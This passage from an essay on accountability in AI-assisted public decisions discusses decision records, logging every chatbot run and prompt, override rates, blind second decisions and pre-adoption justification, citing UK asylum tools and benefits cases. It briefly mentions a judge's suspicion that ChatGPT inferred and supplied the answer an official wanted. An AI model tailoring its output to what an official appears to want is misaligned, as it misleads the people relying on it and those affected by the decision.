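Such records may also affect reviewers. Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems can erode accountability if they weaken users' sense of moral responsibility. A screen with the words "you are deciding to refuse this claim" might counter that better than one with a button marked "continue", but this is a guess that would need testing.

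Naming officials such as child-welfare workers and immigration officers can expose them to threats, so an agency could publish the responsible office and disclose the individual's name only to courts and auditors. When a 12-person committee approves a threshold, it may not be obvious who is responsible for it, but the record can still name the committee and the person who must answer for the decision in public.

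### Model versions, prompts and discarded runs

An official may be able to rerun a chatbot until it gives the answer they want. Suppose a chatbot recommends refusing a claim in 20% of runs and paying it in the rest. An official who wants a refusal and tries up to five times has a 67% chance of getting one (1 − 0.8⁵). If the file contains only the last run, the refusal appears to have independent support. Rewording the prompt between attempts can raise the chance further.

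The record therefore has to include every run on the case, with the prompt, the settings, the documents the system retrieved, and the exact model version. An automatic log is safer than asking officials to save their runs, because they would have a reason to leave out the ones they discarded. Cobbe and colleagues similarly recommend that developers record the approaches they tested and dropped as well as the model they kept. Adjusting a threshold repeatedly until the results suit the team is much like repeatedly rewording a prompt. In the humanities grants case, the prompt was valuable evidence. With the same model version, outsiders could also have tested the judge's suspicion that ChatGPT had inferred which answer the official wanted.

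The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, reports that Britain's Home Office refused to disclose the prompt for one of two AI tools it uses in asylum cases. The department finished introducing the first tool in July 2025 and the second in April 2026. Applicants do not learn that AI is involved and cannot see or correct its summaries of their interviews. A legal opinion the group published in March 2026 concluded that the tools are probably unlawful, but no court had made that finding.

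It could be reasonable to keep some prompts secret, for example if applicants could use them to tailor their answers. That would justify showing the prompts to a court or auditor in confidence, but not deleting them. A harder problem is that an official can paste a file into a chatbot on a private phone, which the agency's logs won't record.

### Override rates and second decisions

A single overall override rate can mislead, as it would have in Kentucky. An agency that publishes its rates should therefore separate harsher overrides from more lenient ones and break both down by office and by group. Green wants agencies to track overrides partly to look for racial disparities.

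Britain has a public register that could include such figures. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* makes an entry mandatory for central government departments, with exemptions, and encourages other public bodies to publish one. The government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* limits the requirement to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, so a department can again argue about how much its tool influences decisions. The Open Rights Group found neither of the two asylum tools in the register.

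According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, officials assessed in March 2026 how well the entries increase public understanding of algorithmic tools and trust in how government uses them. Increasing understanding is a sensible aim, but increasing trust is a doubtful one because an honest entry about a bad tool should reduce trust.

Publishing override rates could also distort them. If journalists treat a low rate as proof of rubber-stamping, managers may press reviewers to override more, and reviewers will do so in cases where nobody is likely to object. In an office with two reviewers, the rate may amount to a personal performance score. The rate is most useful alongside an independent estimate of how many decisions were wrong.

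Blind re-decision can supply that estimate. The agency draws cases at random, including those in which the reviewer accepted the recommendation, and a second reviewer decides them from the file without seeing the output or the first decision. In the earlier example of an office with 99% agreement, reviewers noticed 50 errors but stayed silent about 40. A second reviewer with the same skill and no reason to be afraid would find about four of those in a random sample of 100 accepted cases. If the office's tool were excellent, the second reviewer would find none. Errors that neither reviewer can see would stay hidden unless the second has more time or better evidence.

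Two people can also disagree out of habit, as the doctors in the New York tonsil study may have done. A blind second decision therefore measures inconsistency, but the agency still needs an outcome, an appeal or a more thorough inquiry to identify the mistake. The agency's sample also has to include cases that never reached a reviewer. Sampling only IPIC's recommendations would miss anyone its rules had wrongly left out.

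### Justifying the tool before anyone uses it

Case-by-case records come too late if the agency should never have bought the tool. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency publish a written justification with evidence on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision and whether people can oversee it as planned. The proposal would rule out some uses entirely. For the rest, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

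Green would leave a decision entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could do most or all of the work, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. In cases between these, people would keep deciding alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

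To find out, developers would run cheap laboratory tests with ordinary people to see what mistakes they make and which remedies help. They would then test the staff who will use the tool. The agency would also have to say how it will monitor reviewers afterwards, because their behaviour can change, as it did in Kentucky. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the council's consent before using it. For American state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final rule responds to them.

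This would change who has to answer when something fails. Critics could ask what evidence the police chief had that detectives would catch a system's errors, as well as why the Detroit detective trusted a match. Green thinks staff could still be blamed, but only to the extent that anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job.

The proposal has weaknesses. A laboratory test measures whether people can spot errors, but a caseworker may spot one and keep quiet because of what happened to a colleague. A realistic trial would have to run in the office, with real supervisors. Leaving people to decide alone until research favours the tool can also mean worse decisions, since most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm. Approval can also become a shield. A police chief who once said "the system matched him" could instead say "the council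 approved the system". That answer would be more honest, because voters can remove a council, but the council would need enough expertise and time to have made a real choice.

### What the records could make worse

Written reasons lose much of their value when a language model can produce them in seconds. Software can record who typed each passage and keep any AI draft, as California requires for police reports, but an official can still retype AI text from another screen. An auditor may learn more by interviewing the reviewer about a sampled case soon after the decision, without the written reasons at hand. Someone who considered the case should remember at least what made it difficult, although a reviewer with 60 cases a day may forget even cases they did consider.

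These records take staff time, and how much depends heavily on the design. In an office with 1,000 cases, a two-minute first judgement in each takes about 33 hours, and re-deciding 50 cases at half an hour each takes another 25. Together that is about a week and a half of one person's work, which is worthwhile if the cases concern a child's safety or somebody's income but wasteful if they concern parking permits. Asking for a long explanation in every case would take far more time and would probably produce more boilerplate.

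Detailed logs also let managers watch their staff. If the logs show the time between opening a file and deciding the case, managers can identify a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each case, but they may also penalise an experienced reviewer who recognises simple cases quickly. Cobbe and colleagues warn that the records may reveal private facts about the people the decisions concern, and may attract the police and surveillance agencies. They recommend access controls and a record of who views the logs. An agency could also report review times for whole teams and open an individual reviewer's record only for a stated reason.

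The most serious objection to better records is that they may make it easier to scapegoat individual workers. A file might show that a caseworker first judged a child unsafe, then saw a low score and closed the case. If the child is then hurt, the first judgement is damning, because the caseworker can no longer say that the score was the only information available. This weakens the shield, as intended, but colleagues will learn from the case to enter whatever first judgement is safest for themselves, and the agency will lose the information it wanted. A file that records every click by the caseworker and nothing about staffing would also put the caseworker in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

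One protection is to bar managers from using first judgements to discipline staff, except in cases of dishonesty or gross neglect, so that staff can be as frank as the air traffic controller Robin Wascher was. Another is to record the working conditions: how many cases the reviewer had that day, what training they had received, and any instruction to follow the tool. People reading a record that covers only the user will tend to blame the user, but CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* examines users, technical design and organisations as separate influences on automation bias.

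### A model decision record

The record below is for an invented benefits claim. Fields marked "experiments" or "cases" have supporting evidence, but none of it comes from testing the complete record in a public agency.

| Field | Example entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement before seeing the output | Pay; 10:04 | Experiments, on members of the public |
| Output shown to the reviewer | Score 68, threshold 70, "refuse"; 10:09 | Argument |
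| Reviewer's view after seeing it | Probably eligible | Argument |
| Final decision and login | Refuse; caseworker 214; 10:12 | Cases: the humanities grants |
| Fact that counted most, and whether the tool had it | Missed rent payment; yes | Experiments on accountability, but not on this question |
| Author of the written reasons | AI draft, edited by the caseworker; draft kept | Argument |
| Who set the threshold, when and why | Head of benefits; 3 March; budget | Cases: England's exam grades |
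| Model version, prompts and all runs | Version 4.2; two runs, the first said "pay" | Cases for prompts; argument for discarded runs |
| Working conditions | 62 cases that day; told to clear the backlog | Argument |
| Blind second decision, if sampled | Pay | Argument |
| Later correction | Paid on appeal; the rent had arrived | Argument |

An overseer who saw only the final decision would conclude that the caseworker agreed with the tool. The full record shows that the caseworker wanted to pay, still thought the claimant was probably eligible after seeing the score, and refused on a busy day under a threshold that a manager had chosen to save money. It also shows that the tool had recommended payment a few minutes earlier. The claimant could use the rent payment to correct the decision, and a council could use the threshold entry to question the manager.

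An agency that cannot do all of this should start by recording the first judgement, the final decision and the name of the person who set the threshold, and then re-decide a small random sample of cases. The first two fields take little time to fill in, and the third needs updating only when the threshold changes. The random sample matters most in offices where reviewers almost never disagree with the tool, because their other records will contain little to examine.
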